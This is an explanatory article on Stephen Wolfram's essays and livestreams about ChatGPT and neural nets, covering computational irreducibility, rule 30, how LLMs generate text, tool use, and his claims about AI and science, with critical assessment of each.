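# Stephen Wolfram's Writings and Livestreams on ChatGPT, Neural Nets and AI

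## What does Wolfram publish on AI, and what ideas does it rest on?

Stephen Wolfram is a physicist and computer scientist who founded the software company Wolfram Research and is its chief executive. He took his doctorate at 20, worked first in particle physics and built his first program for doing mathematics in 1979, as he and the podcaster Joe Walker discuss in *Stephen Wolfram — Constructing the Computational Paradigm*. His company introduced Mathematica, a system for mathematical and technical computing, in 1988, and later Wolfram|Alpha, a website that computes answers to questions. Between the two he published *A New Kind of Science* (2002), a long book arguing that scientists should study simple programs the way they have studied equations. Since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, he has explained to a wide audience how such systems work. He has also used ideas from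 the 2002 book to argue that AI will never complete science and that nobody can foresee everything an AI will do.

ChatGPT and its rivals run on large language models (LLMs), neural nets trained to predict the next piece of text. Wolfram argues that an LLM needs a separate system for exact computation, and his company, Wolfram Research, sells one. In February 2026 he announced a "Foundation Tool" to give LLM systems access to the company's technology. In June, *Launching Version 15 of Wolfram Language & Mathematica* (Wolfram, 2026) presented a built-in AI assistant and a set of tools for AI agents. This commercial interest is a reason to treat his argument with some caution, though he held the underlying theory for decades before there was an LLM market.

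### Essays, books and livestreams

Wolfram's website lists 38 posts under artificial intelligence, dated from May 2013 to September 2026. The early ones are occasional pieces, including one on an image-identification program in 2015, one on computational law and an "AI constitution" in 2016, and one on his testimony to the US Senate in June 2019. He added nothing for the next three and a half years. On 9 January 2023 he proposed Wolfram|Alpha as a source of computational knowledge for ChatGPT, and he published ten more posts that year. Six of the eleven posts from 2023 are about his own company's products, and the list does not separate product launches from essays.

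The essays are long and include a good deal of his own history. *What's the Future for Pure Math Research in the Age of AI?* (Wolfram, 2026) opens by recalling that when Mathematica came out in 1988, there was talk of mathematics becoming pointless. It has thirteen headed parts, including one on a new high-level language for pure mathematics. Some essays become short books. His best-known one, on how ChatGPT works, came out on 14 February 2023, and his own imprint, Wolfram Media, then published it as a 112-page book, *What Is ChatGPT Doing ... and Why Does It Work?* (Wolfram, 2023).

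Wolfram also livestreams often. By June 2026, his official page, Stephen Wolfram Livestreams, listed 168 episodes of a weekly science and technology Q&A "for kids and others", 56 of a series on the future of science and technology, and 990 in which viewers watch him run software design meetings. Wolfram Research's site has transcripts of some sessions. In *Business Innovation Managing Life QA February 18 2026 Transcript*, a viewer proposes an app that would estimate the probability that a meeting could have been an email, and Wolfram soon describes an AI system trained on the four million emails he has exchanged over 35 years.

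Wolfram's *What is ChatGPT doing...and why does it work?* (2023) was a "live and unscripted Ask Me Anything" streamed on 17 February, three days after the essay of the same name. The video runs to about three hours, and he starts talking at 9 minutes 55 seconds. He first gives a rough outline of what goes on inside ChatGPT, then discusses why it produces meaningful text, and takes questions from the audience. By May 2024 the recording had about 2.15 million views. He had already given a spoken explanation in January, when The Stephen Wolfram Podcast released *Stephen Wolfram Answers Live Questions About ChatGPT* (2023), a 48-minute reply to a viewer who asked how ChatGPT works. The spoken versions show how he thinks and cover questions the essays don't, but an improvised answer is weaker evidence of his settled view than an essay he has had time to revise.

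### Rule 30, rule 90 and computational irreducibility

Nearly all of this rests on one idea, computational irreducibility, which is easiest to explain with a cellular automaton. A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells, each updated step by step by a fixed rule that depends only on nearby cells. In the simplest kind, each cell in a row is either white (0) or black (1), and its next colour depends on its current colour and those of its two immediate neighbours. Three cells can have eight colour combinations, and a rule specifies an outcome for each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules, which Wolfram numbers from 0 to 255.

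Rule 30 can be written with two logical operations. OR gives 1 if at least one input is 1, and XOR gives 1 if exactly one is. The new cell in rule 30 is *left XOR (centre OR right)*. Rule 90 leaves out the centre cell, so the new cell is *left XOR right*. Both start here from a single black cell, and each new row extends one cell further on both sides.

| Step | Rule 30 | Rule 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
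| 1 | 111 | 101 |
| 2 | 11001 | 10001 |
| 3 | 1101111 | 1010101 |
| 4 | 110010001 | 100000001 |

In rule 30, the three cells above the middle cell at step 2 are all 1, so *centre OR right* is 1, and XORing that with the left cell gives 0. Each update is easy to do by hand, but computing the centre cell at step n directly takes about n² updates. The millionth one takes about a trillion, and nobody knows a shortcut. The centre column has no obvious pattern to exploit either. Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, reports that it does not settle into a repeating cycle in the first billion steps, and that black and white cells occur almost equally often.

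Rule 90 also draws an intricate pattern, but there a formula gives any cell directly. The pattern is Pascal's triangle with odd numbers in black and even numbers in white. At step t, a cell x places to the right of centre is black exactly when t + x is even and the binomial coefficient

$$\binom{t}{(t+x)/2}$$

is odd. Nobody has to compute that large number to check whether it is odd. It is odd when every 1 in the binary form of (t + x)/2 lines up with a 1 in the binary form of t. For the cell 28 places right of centre at step 100, (t + x)/2 is 64. In binary 64 is 1000000 and 100 is 1100100; the single 1 lines up, and the cell is black. That took a comparison of seven digits, against thousands of cell updates.

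The formula exists because XORing a value with itself gives 0. Over two steps of rule 90, a cell's original value reaches it twice, once through each neighbour, and cancels, leaving the XOR of the cells two places to either side. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) works through the same cancellation for rule 102, where each cell becomes the XOR of itself and its right-hand neighbour. After 2ⁿ steps, a cell is the XOR of two starting cells. For 1,024 steps, direct simulation needs 524,800 updates, while the short program scans along the row and adds two bits.

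In rule 30 the terms do not cancel, because when its OR gives 1, the result does not show whether one input was 1 or both were. Condrey (2026) describes the OR as a latch in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*, and uses it to prove that no column of rule 30, started from any finite set of black cells, ever becomes constant. In rule 90, by contrast, a column can stay white forever.

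Wolfram's general term for the rule 30 situation is computational irreducibility. Wolfram writes in *A New Kind of Science* that the only way to predict such a system is to go through "almost as many steps of computation as the evolution of the system itself". Even someone who knows the rule and the starting row exactly has to do this work, so the limit doesn't come from missing information.

Rule 30 is Wolfram's favourite illustration, but nobody has proved that it is irreducible. In October 2019 he offered $10,000 for the answer to each of three questions about the centre column: whether it ever becomes periodic, whether the two colours occur equally often in the long run, and whether finding the nth cell always takes effort at least proportional to n. In October 2026 Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler, a website on open problems, reported in *Rule 30* that all three were open. Condrey's result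 rules out the simplest kind of periodicity but not any longer cycle. On the third question, *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata* (2026) analyses other ways of representing the pattern but does not establish a minimum effort for finding a given centre cell. Even a "yes" to that question would leave a large shortcut possible, because a method with effort proportional to n would take far less work than n² updates.

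### The larger framework

An irreducible process can still have predictable features, which Wolfram calls pockets of reducibility. Rule 30 has several. Every cell outside the growing triangle is white, and one can tell immediately whether a cell lies outside. The diagonals parallel to the right edge all repeat, with periods that are powers of two, though the 54th takes 4,194,304 rows to do so. None of this regularity helps predict the centre column. Wolfram told Walker that any irreducible system has infinitely many such pockets, and that each one found is a possible invention or scientific law. He concludes that there will always be more to discover. Wolfram (2026) still uses the idea, applying irreducibility to natural selection in *Endless Forms Most Beautiful and Most Wonderful*.

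Wolfram expects irreducibility in almost any system that does not look simple, not just in a few unusual automata. He bases this on his Principle of Computational Equivalence, the hypothesis that almost all systems whose behaviour is not obviously simple can do equally sophisticated computations. To predict such a system without working through every step, a brain, a computer or a set of equations would have to be computationally more powerful than the system, and if the Principle holds, it usually isn't. The Principle therefore implies that a neural net, however large, has no special way to skip those steps.

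The 256 rules are a tiny part of what Wolfram calls the computational universe, the space of all possible programs. No one has designed or found a use for most of these programs. He found rule 30 by running simple programs one after another to see what they did, and he thinks the rest of the space is full of things people have not yet learned to care about.

The ruliad, which Wolfram introduced in a November 2021 essay, goes much further. He returned to it in "What Ultimately Is There? Metaphysics and the Ruliad" (February 2026), written with a Templeton World Charity Foundation grant for "Computational Metaphysics". Shelton (2026), in *Wolfram's Ruliad Needs an Observer It Cannot Contain*, quotes its definition, "the entangled limit of all possible computational processes", and its claim that the ruliad is everything there is. Shelton objects that a totality of rules still needs somebody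 to observe it. It is also hard to think of an observation that would contradict a theory in which every possible computation happens. Wolfram's arguments about AI use a more modest part of the theory, in which different kinds of observers sit at different places in "rulial space" and pick out different regularities. He told Walker that humans think of space as having a definite state at each moment because light from nearby things arrives long before the brain has registered it. A creature of another size, or an AI, might divide up the world differently.

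Computational language is the practical part of Wolfram's framework. He uses the term for a formal language that can describe things in the world, as well as operations inside a computer, precisely enough to compute with them. His example is the Wolfram Language, which his company sells. He told Walker that the ambition is to "describe the whole world computationally". He thinks people need such a language to say exactly what they want computed.

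### Objections to the framework

The Principle of Computational Equivalence is an unproven hypothesis. Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022), in *Setting the Demons Loose*, points out that mathematicians have shown only a very limited number of cellular automata, such as Rule 110, to be universal, meaning able to carry out any computation. Wolfram extends the claim of universality to every automaton that does not settle into constant or oscillating behaviour, and then to natural processes, and both extensions are open to dispute. Wolfram responds by collecting cases. In 2007 he offered a prize for settling whether a particular very simple Turing machine (an idealised computer with a tape) was universal. Within months someone proved that it was, and he counts the result as strong further evidence. It is evidence, but a handful of successes among systems chosen for study is weak support for a claim about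 "almost all" systems.

Even if we accept the Principle, it implies less unpredictability than it seems to. Universal systems are subject to the halting problem, which means no single procedure can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will ever stop. But as Tabatabaei Ghomi observes, there can still be many different procedures that each give the right answer for a broad class of cases.

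Irreducibility has no single agreed formal definition, and it is unclear how many steps count as "almost as many". Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, defined a process as irreducible if computing its nth state means following approximately the same path as computing all the earlier ones. They proved that no method can compute the nth state of such a process faster than simulating it. But *Explaining Emergence* (2023) still lists rule 110 as a candidate awaiting a rigorous proof. Others treat rule 110 as irreducible because it is universal, so whether even this best-understood example has been proven irreducible depends on the definition used.

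In 2004, the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld raised a more practical challenge in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, which asked what happens if one gives up exact detail. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, translated each block into a single coarse cell, and searched for a new rule to run on the coarse cells. Coarsening first and then running the new rule had to give the same result as running the original rule and then coarsening. They succeeded for 240 of the 256 rules. Rule 146, for instance, produces a pattern that looks random. But if its cells are grouped in threes, and a group counts as black only when all three cells are black, the coarse pattern follows rule 128, under which black regions shrink away. They concluded that irreducibility "is not a good measure of physical complexity".

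The headline number somewhat overstates the result. Coarse-graining a rule does not always make it simpler, and nobody has proved that rule 146 was irreducible. Rule 110, the one elementary rule they regarded as proven irreducible, reduced to a simple rule only in a trivial way, by tracking a five-cell block that can appear in the starting row but never afterwards. They could not coarse-grain 16 of the rules, including rule 30, and did not know whether this was for a deep reason or because they lacked computing power. Wolfram, replying in Physical Review Focus' *Complexity is Elusive*, called it a "nice, small paper", useful if not very surprising, and said the interesting issue was when such large-scale rules emerge. His reply is fair, since pockets of reducibility already allow for such rules. But it is also a concession, because people then can't tell from a system's irreducibility whether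 there is a shortcut to the particular thing they want to know about it.

Physicists have long been able to predict the temperature and pressure of a gas, even though nobody can follow every molecule in it. Tabatabaei Ghomi argues more generally that irreducibility rules out prediction only to the maximum standard of precision, and that scientists seldom need such precision.

Wolfram's remaining claim is weaker than "complex systems are unpredictable" but still substantial. No single method can answer every question about what a universal system does in the long run, and for systems like rule 30, decades of research have found no way to get the exact details except by running them. Whether a shortcut exists depends on the question. There is probably none for finding the trillionth cell of rule 30's centre column, but the fate of a large black region in rule 146 can be predicted without running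 the system. An argument from irreducibility to a limit on AI, or on anyone's ability to foresee what an AI will do, therefore has to show that the question it concerns has no shortcut.

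## How does Wolfram explain ChatGPT, and what does he think it lacks?

ChatGPT writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every token that might come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Wolfram builds his February 2023 essay around this loop, asking first where the probabilities come from and then why text produced this way means anything. He runs most of his demonstrations on GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that fits on a desktop computer. The figures he gives for ChatGPT are those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights.

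### One token at a time

The essay's first example is the unfinished sentence "The best thing about AI is its ability to". GPT-2's five most likely next words are *learn* (4.5%), *predict* (3.5%), *make* (3.2%), *understand* (3.1%) and *do* (2.9%), and the other 83% is spread over about 50,000 tokens. Wolfram shows that GPT-2's text soon becomes repetitive if it always uses the top word, and improves if a random draw sometimes picks a lower-ranked one.

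A setting called temperature, T, controls how often this happens. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and divides by the total, so that the results again add up to 1:

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

If the five words were the whole vocabulary, their chances would be:

| Word | T = 0.2 | T = 0.8 | T = 1 (unchanged) | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| learn | 57.7% | 27.9% | 26.2% | 22.9% |
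| predict | 16.4% | 20.4% | 20.3% | 20.2% |
| make | 10.5% | 18.2% | 18.6% | 19.4% |
| understand | 9.0% | 17.5% | 18.0% | 19.0% |
| do | 6.4% | 16.1% | 16.9% | 18.4% |

At T = 0.2 the power is 5, which turns a modest lead for *learn* into a large one, since 4.5⁵ is about 1,845 and 3.5⁵ is about 525. As T approaches 0, the top word is chosen every time. *The Files are in the Computer* (2024), an analysis of copyright and generative AI, also explains that high temperatures make the probabilities more equal. Wolfram reports that 0.8 seems best for essays and admits that there is no theory behind the number. It barely changes the relative probabilities of the top five words and mainly makes unlikely words rarer. For example, *learn* starts out 450 times as likely as a word at 0.01%, and at T = 0.8 it is about 2,070 times as likely.

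### From counting words to a neural net

ChatGPT needs a model that can estimate next-word probabilities for sequences nobody has written, because nearly every long passage it has to continue is new. In principle, the probabilities could come from counting which words follow a phrase everywhere it occurs in a huge body of text. But 40,000 common words make 1.6 billion possible pairs and about 60 trillion triples, while the web and digitised books together hold only a few hundred billion words. Wolfram notes that the possible 20-word fragments outnumber the particles in the universe.

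Wolfram uses "model" in a physicist's sense. Someone who has timed a cannonball falling from a few floors of a tower can fit a curve to the measurements and use it to estimate the time from a floor they didn't test. That curve has two or three adjustable numbers, while GPT-3 has 175 billion.

Those numbers are the weights of a neural net. Each unit, or neuron, takes values from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the total through a fixed function, often one that turns negative numbers into 0. With inputs 2 and 3, weights 0.5 and −1 and a constant of 1, the total is 1 − 3 + 1 = −1, which this function turns into 0. To set the weights, a training program measures how far the net's outputs are from the right ones (the loss), uses calculus to find the small changes in the weights that would reduce the loss fastest, makes those changes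 and repeats. For language, the text itself provides the right answers, because one can hide the end of any passage and have the net predict it. Wolfram acknowledges that most of the details are lore that engineers found by trial and error.

A neural net handles only numbers, so each token first becomes a long list of numbers called an embedding. Tokens that people use in similar ways get similar lists, so *alligator* is near *crocodile*, while *turnip* is far from *eagle*. The lists have 768 numbers in GPT-2 and 12,288 in GPT-3. The net adds a second list for the token's position in the text.

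The lists then pass through a stack of attention blocks, 12 in GPT-2 and 96 in GPT-3. This design, called a transformer, lets the net draw on words far back in the text. Each block has attention heads (again 12 and 96), and each head works on its own portion of the lists. For a given token, a head assigns a weight to every token up to that point and mixes their numbers in those proportions, so information from a subject can reach a verb many words later. Ordinary neurons transform the mixture and pass the result to the next block. After the last block, the net turns the final token's list into about 50,000 probabilities.

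For each token, the numbers pass once through about 400 layers, and GPT-3 uses each of its weights once. The only loop is outside the net, where ChatGPT adds the chosen token to the text and processes the whole text again. Wolfram also describes a further stage of training that makes the system a better chatbot. People rate its answers, a second net learns to predict the ratings, and those predictions guide further changes to the first net.

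### Why does the text make sense?

Wolfram thinks ChatGPT writes well because language is simpler and more law-like than anyone thought. In his view, ChatGPT picked up regularities during training in how people put meanings together, and he expects scientists to be able to write them down one day as "laws of language". Ordinary grammar supplies only some of these laws. For example, his sentence "Inquisitive electrons eat blue theories for fish" is grammatical but meaningless.

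Wolfram proposes a "semantic grammar", with rules about kinds of things rather than parts of speech, such as the rule that objects can move. A sentence about an elephant travelling to the Moon would satisfy these rules, since they test whether a sentence is meaningful, not whether it is true. He thinks people already have one small piece of this grammar in logic, because Aristotle's syllogisms are sentence patterns that hold whatever words fill them. He hopes to build the rest into a computational language.

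Wolfram tested whether a transformer can learn rules without being told them, using strings of brackets in which every opening bracket must have a later partner. A net with one attention block and 8 heads did not learn much. With two blocks and about 400,000 weights, training converged after some 10 million examples. This net correctly gave almost no chance to a string ending while brackets were still open. But after a balanced string, it gave a 15% chance to another closing bracket, which is never legal there. It could complete runs of opening brackets only up to a certain length.

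This supports the part of his claim that a transformer can absorb nested structure, of the kind sentences have, from examples alone. The experiment provides little evidence about semantic grammar, because brackets have no meaning. The failures were probably due to the training, though he blames them on the net being "too computationally shallow". The task needs only a running count: add 1 for an opening bracket, subtract 1 for a closing one, never go below 0 and finish at 0. Two layers can be enough for this, since Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*, constructed a two-layer transformer that generates correctly nested brackets up to any fixed depth.

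Other evidence in the essay fits poorly with his claim that language follows simple laws. He plotted the path that generated text takes through the space of embeddings, looking for something like laws of motion, and concedes that the result looks like a mess. He also estimates that GPT-3 has nearly one weight for every word of its training text, which is less compression than simple laws would suggest. Wolfram replies that the net's encoding is probably far from the most compact one. He may be right, but ChatGPT's success shows only that language is regular enough for a very large net to learn. The simplicity of language remains a conjecture until someone finds a compact encoding.

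### The minimal models

Eighteen months later, in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, Wolfram simplified neural nets as much as he could to find out what training does. He began with an ordinary net of about 100 adjustable numbers that computed a simple function with a few jumps. It still worked when he rounded its weights to a limited set of values. A sparser net, in which each neuron took input from at most two others, could still learn the function, and he then stopped using continuous numbers altogether.

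His replacement was a "rule array", a cellular automaton in which each cell at each step can follow either of two rules. Each choice of rule acts as a weight. To train the array, he flipped one choice at random, ran the array, and kept the change unless the result was further from the target. Neutral changes accumulated until one more flip suddenly improved the result.

One target was a pattern that starts from a single black cell and dies out after exactly 30 steps. An array of AND and XOR operations produced it after 1,705 mutations, 780 of which contributed to the final array. Wolfram also used 50,000 mutations to teach an array the function from his first example, coding each number as the position of a black cell. He concludes that AND and XOR arrays can learn any logical function that gives 0 when all its inputs are 0. The two operations cannot produce any other logical functions. A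 simplified transformer, also trained by random mutation, continued a sine wave far beyond its training data but could not correctly continue a more complicated curve.

The successful arrays looked like a jumble. For one of the survival problems, a person can easily build a neat solution by putting the second rule in a single well-chosen place, but random mutation usually misses it and finds a tangled one that also works. The arrays Wolfram engineered by hand for particular functions were readable but considerably larger. He compares training to building a wall from whatever stones are lying around. The stones are pieces of irreducible computation, and training keeps those that happen to fit. He expects some pockets of reducibility, but no general explanation of how a trained system works. In a livestream on 31 October 2025, he applied this to LLMs, saying that much of what goes on in them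 is "lumps of irreducible computation" with no good human narrative.

The experiments do show that training can succeed without arriving at anything an engineer would design. But he judges the arrays largely by how they look, and a mechanism can look like noise to someone who does not know how to read it. Nanda and colleagues (2023) found such a case in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained a small transformer to add two numbers a and b modulo 113, so that the count returns to 0 after 112. By breaking its internal values down into waves, they worked out that the net represents each number as an angle on a circle and adds the angles with a textbook identity:

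$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

The net then scores every candidate answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct. With a single frequency w, some wrong answers score almost as well, so the net adds up the scores from several frequencies. Removing those frequencies ruined its performance. Nobody had programmed this method. The net was trained on only about 30% of the possible sums and got the rest right, which would be surprising if it had found a tangled computation that merely fitted the examples. Wolfram's survival targets don't require this kind of generalisation, so they are a poor guide to how often training finds a real method.

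Large models are harder to interpret. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, traces how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku produces individual answers. When the model adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates the sum while another computes that it ends in 5. When it writes a rhyming couplet, candidate rhyme words are active inside it before the second line begins, so although it outputs one word at a time, it doesn't compute only the next word. But the method gave a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. Wolfram could fairly call these findings pockets of reducibility. According to his theory, such pockets exist, but the theory doesn't estimate how much of a network they cover. It would need that estimate to support a forecast that explanation will mostly fail.

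### Shallow computation and the Wolfram|Alpha remedy

Wolfram thinks LLMs mainly lack the ability to do long, exact computations. A single pass through GPT-3 has about 400 layers however hard the question is, so it cannot carry out thousands of steps that each depend on the one before. ChatGPT can write essays despite this limit, so Wolfram infers that essay writing is "computationally shallower" than people had assumed. He also thinks that the more fully a system uses its computing power, the harder it is to train, because training depends on regularities and irreducible computation has few.

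He had made the practical case a month before the ChatGPT essay. Wolfram (2023), in *Wolfram|Alpha as the Way to Bring Computational Knowledge Superpowers to ChatGPT*, asked the chatbot how far Chicago is from Tokyo and got a convincing wrong answer. If the figure had been in its training text, ChatGPT could have repeated it, but examples of other distances are not enough to work this one out. That takes the coordinates of both cities and a formula, and Wolfram|Alpha has both. When he pasted in its result, ChatGPT accepted the correction. (A reader pointed out that the essay gives two different Wolfram|Alpha distances, 6,313 and 6,296 miles, so a computed answer can still depend on choices such as which point counts as Chicago.)

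ChatGPT also got 3⁷³ wrong, and it misranked the countries of Central America by size even though it seemed to have learned their areas. Neither failure involves irreducibility. Computing 3⁷³, for example, takes only six squarings to reach 3⁶⁴ and then two multiplications, by 3⁸ and by 3. The examples show that ChatGPT in early 2023 was unreliable at short exact procedures. This is a different weakness from being unable to do long ones, and better training might fix it.

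In March 2023, *ChatGPT Gets Its Wolfram Superpowers* (Wolfram, 2023) presented a plugin that did the pasting automatically. ChatGPT wrote a query, sent it to Wolfram|Alpha, read the result and composed a reply. Such a request to outside software is now called a tool call. With the plugin, ChatGPT got the Tokyo–Chicago distance right and could also draw the route.

The February 2026 "Foundation Tool" extends the same idea. In *Making Wolfram Tech Available as a Foundation Tool for LLM Systems*, Wolfram recalls that in 2023 people did not know whether LLMs would need tools, and he believes the years since have shown he was right that they do. The product uses "computation-augmented generation", which computes new material to fit the question and feeds it to the LLM, whereas existing systems often feed in relevant passages from stored documents. Developers can connect the tool to an existing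 LLM system, use a ready-made agent that combines it with an LLM, or build in separate components. Version 15 of the Wolfram Language, which followed in June, brought the combination of LLMs and Wolfram's computational tools into his company's main product.

The tool can make a calculation exact, but the LLM still has to call it when a calculation is needed, send it the right query and report the answer accurately. The company's sales page, Wolfram's *Artificial Intelligence*, therefore overstates when it promises that an LLM combined with the tool will "create reliable results".

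### What reasoning models change

Since 2024, AI companies have trained LLMs to write out long intermediate steps before they answer. These reasoning models get much more out of the outer loop, because each token they write goes back in as input. Writing 10,000 tokens allows 10,000 passes through the layers, each building on the last. OpenAI (2024) reported in *Learning to Reason with LLMs* that its first such model, o1, averaged 74% on that year's AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American school students, while GPT-4o, which did not reason this way, averaged 12%.

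In the October 2025 livestream, Wolfram listed chain-of-thought reasoning among several "incremental engineering improvements" that had not "hit anything out of the park". He said that LLMs do roughly what people do off the top of their heads, and that neither can run code in their heads. He called the LLM a "wild animal" and argued that most of the remaining value lies in the harness around it, meaning tools and conventional software. But he also gave an example that doesn't fit this view well. He had given an LLM 100 integer sequences and asked for formulas. For about two of them, where his usual tools and lookups had failed, it "thought for a long time" and produced a more or less correct formula. He suspected that it had found the result somewhere in the literature.

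There is a theoretical reason to think "incremental" is the wrong word. Merrill and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, studied how allowing a transformer more intermediate steps changes what it can compute. If the number of steps grows in proportion to the length of the input, it can solve problems that most theorists believe it can't solve without them. If the number can grow as any fixed power of the length, and the standard design is changed slightly, it can solve exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, roughly those that count as feasible. Simulating rule 30 is one of these problems. Wolfram's 2023 point about a single pass was sound, but it does not apply to a model that can write as many intermediate steps as it needs.

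The theorem is about what some setting of the weights could do, but training may not find that setting, so Wolfram's trade-off still has some force. In the livestream he said that "what computes more is harder to train", and that he was unsure whether anyone could build computation into the LLM itself. Reasoning models have at least shown that training can greatly improve how a model uses the outer loop.

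Inefficiency is a better argument for giving a language model tools than impossibility. Finding rule 30's centre cell at step 1,000 by direct simulation takes about a million cell updates. A model of GPT-3's size, writing one cell per token, would do at least 175 billion calculations for each update, while an ordinary program needs only a handful. Even if the model made an error only once in 100,000 tokens, it would make about ten errors, and in rule 30 one wrong cell can make many later cells wrong. It takes far less computation for the model to write a short program and have a conventional computer run it. That program could be in the Wolfram Language, which has a large store of built-in data, but a few lines of Python would work just as well for rule 30.

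## Can AI solve science and mathematics, and could other minds exceed ours?

In *Can AI Solve Science?* (5 March 2024), Wolfram answers "inevitably and firmly no". By AI he means a system trained on examples, usually including a great deal of human writing, and by solving science he means answering every remaining question. He argues that some processes are irreducible, so neither a person nor a neural net can find out everything they will do without running them. These processes contain pockets of reducibility, where scientists do their work, but any given kind of net can find only some of them. Science also requires more than prediction, because people want explanations they can follow and someone has to decide which of endlessly many facts are worth knowing.

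If the Principle of Computational Equivalence holds, the point about irreducible processes is sound, but it applies equally to human scientists. Wolfram compares it with Gödel's theorem, which shows that no workable set of axioms can settle every question in arithmetic. Mathematicians have known this since 1931 and have kept proving theorems. Even if nobody can finish science, Wolfram needs the rest of his argument to show how much of it AI will do and whether people will do any.

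### What his neural nets could predict

In the simplest of his experiments, Wolfram gave a small net part of a sine curve, such as a weight bobbing on a spring might trace, and asked it to continue the curve. The net reproduced the part it had seen and then went wrong. More training did not help much, and larger nets helped but did not solve the problem. When he changed the fixed function that each neuron applies, the net went wrong in a different way. He concludes that there is no "model-less model", since every net has assumptions built into it. That seems right, but he also admits that a net trained on many families of functions would surely get the sine curve. He objects only that it would be matching patterns it had seen before, which is much the same as what a physicist does when she recognises a spring.

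Wolfram then tried a cellular automaton whose patterns mix simple and complicated regions. He trained a 59-layer net with about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples, each 64 cells wide. The net was given the top half of a pattern and had to predict the bottom half. It was usually right where the behaviour was simple and only "vaguely right" elsewhere, and small errors grew from row to row. Further training improved it, though he expected little more improvement. But the error had sometimes dropped suddenly during training, and he couldn't rule out more such drops. Another net, trained on the paths of three bodies moving under each other's gravity, did fairly well on simple orbits and worse on complicated ones.

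Wolfram reads this last failure as further evidence that the three-body problem is irreducible. The evidence is weak, because a basic net could miss a shortcut even if one exists. GPT-3 has more than 200,000 times as many parameters as his cellular automaton net.

The experiment that bears most on mathematics used strings of letters. One rule turns A into BBB, another turns BB into A, and the task is to get from A to BABA:

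A → BBB → BA → BBBB → BAB → BBBBB → BABB → BBBBBB → BABBB → BABA

Proving a theorem has the same form, with axioms to start from and permitted deductions as the moves. Wolfram first trained a small transformer to write out whole paths, and it began well but made illegal moves near the end. He then had a net estimate only how far each string was from the target, and restricted it to legal moves. This version reached BABA. (He says it took slightly more steps than the shortest path. That can't be right, because with these rules the numbers of As and Bs force every route to take exactly nine steps.)

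He thought this approach could work on exercises and competition problems, which people choose to be hard but not too hard. At the frontier of research he expected to run into irreducibility, "making it hard for AI to help too much", and he thought AI would mainly help there with writing code. Neither irreducibility nor the Principle implies that AI's help will be so limited. Some theorems certainly have no short proof, but the theory doesn't show that the ones mathematicians care about are among them. Wolfram based his forecast on small nets and a guess about where the hard problems lie. In his closing notes, he acknowledged that later engineering advances might change even his "big-picture" conclusions.

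### Understanding the answers and choosing the questions

Wolfram has his own example of a correct result that nobody understands. On 29 January 2000 he found the simplest possible single axiom for logic:

$$((a\cdot b)\cdot c)\cdot(a\cdot((a\cdot c)\cdot a)) = c$$

The dot stands for NAND, which gives 0 only when both inputs are 1. Anyone can confirm the equation by trying the eight combinations of 0 and 1. Surprisingly, every law of logic follows from it, and Wolfram needed automated theorem-proving software to show that. In January 2025, for the result's 25th anniversary, he returned to it in *Who Can Understand the Proof?*. After studying the proof again with the latest AI tools, he reported in a livestream on 15 May 2026 that it was "still incomprehensible", with no "human handholds".

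In the same session he said that human understanding is both the purpose of science and its bottleneck. On this view, an AI could keep producing correct results forever without doing science. That partly depends on how science is defined. If an AI correctly predicted which drug would cure a disease, patients would benefit even if no one could follow its reasoning.

Wolfram takes a similar view of choosing what to study. In the 2024 essay he says there is no abstract "interestingness" for an AI to discover, because people's choices make things interesting, and a net trained on the existing literature will look for "more of the same". In one of his own findings, however, a mechanical test did pick out what people found interesting. He listed the theorems of basic logic, starting with the simplest, and marked those that do not follow from earlier ones. They were almost exactly the theorems that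 textbooks name. Logic is a small and tidy case, as he acknowledges, and the same test would be a poor guide to what is interesting in topology or number theory.

 

### The mathematics of 2026

By September 2026, with AI solving one open problem after another, Wolfram was "getting a bit impatient" with talk of handing mathematical research over to it. In his essay of 28 September on the future of pure mathematics, he says that AI has been most useful to him for searching the literature by theme, and that it can also combine results from different places to reach a surprising conclusion. People do this too, but they have typically read hundreds of papers, while an AI has in effect read millions and can easily try out combinations. In the May livestream he had compared AI proofs to hopping across lily pads, from a fact in one paper to a fact in another. In the essay, he argues that great mathematics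 is defined by its questions, and that at its core is "the human imagination that guides what questions to ask".

AI had already done more than Wolfram expected in 2024. By July 2026, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The conjecture is about maps that turn one list of numbers into another by polynomial formulas. Each map has a determinant, which measures how it stretches volume near a point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map undoes the first. For example, (x, y) → (x, y + x²) has determinant 1, and (x, y) → (x, y − x²) undoes it. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge reported that the mathematician Terence Tao thought it "highly unlikely" that brute force had found the counterexample. This counts against another of Wolfram's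 2024 claims, that AI's potential for discovery "pales in comparison" with what people can find by running programs and searching systematically.

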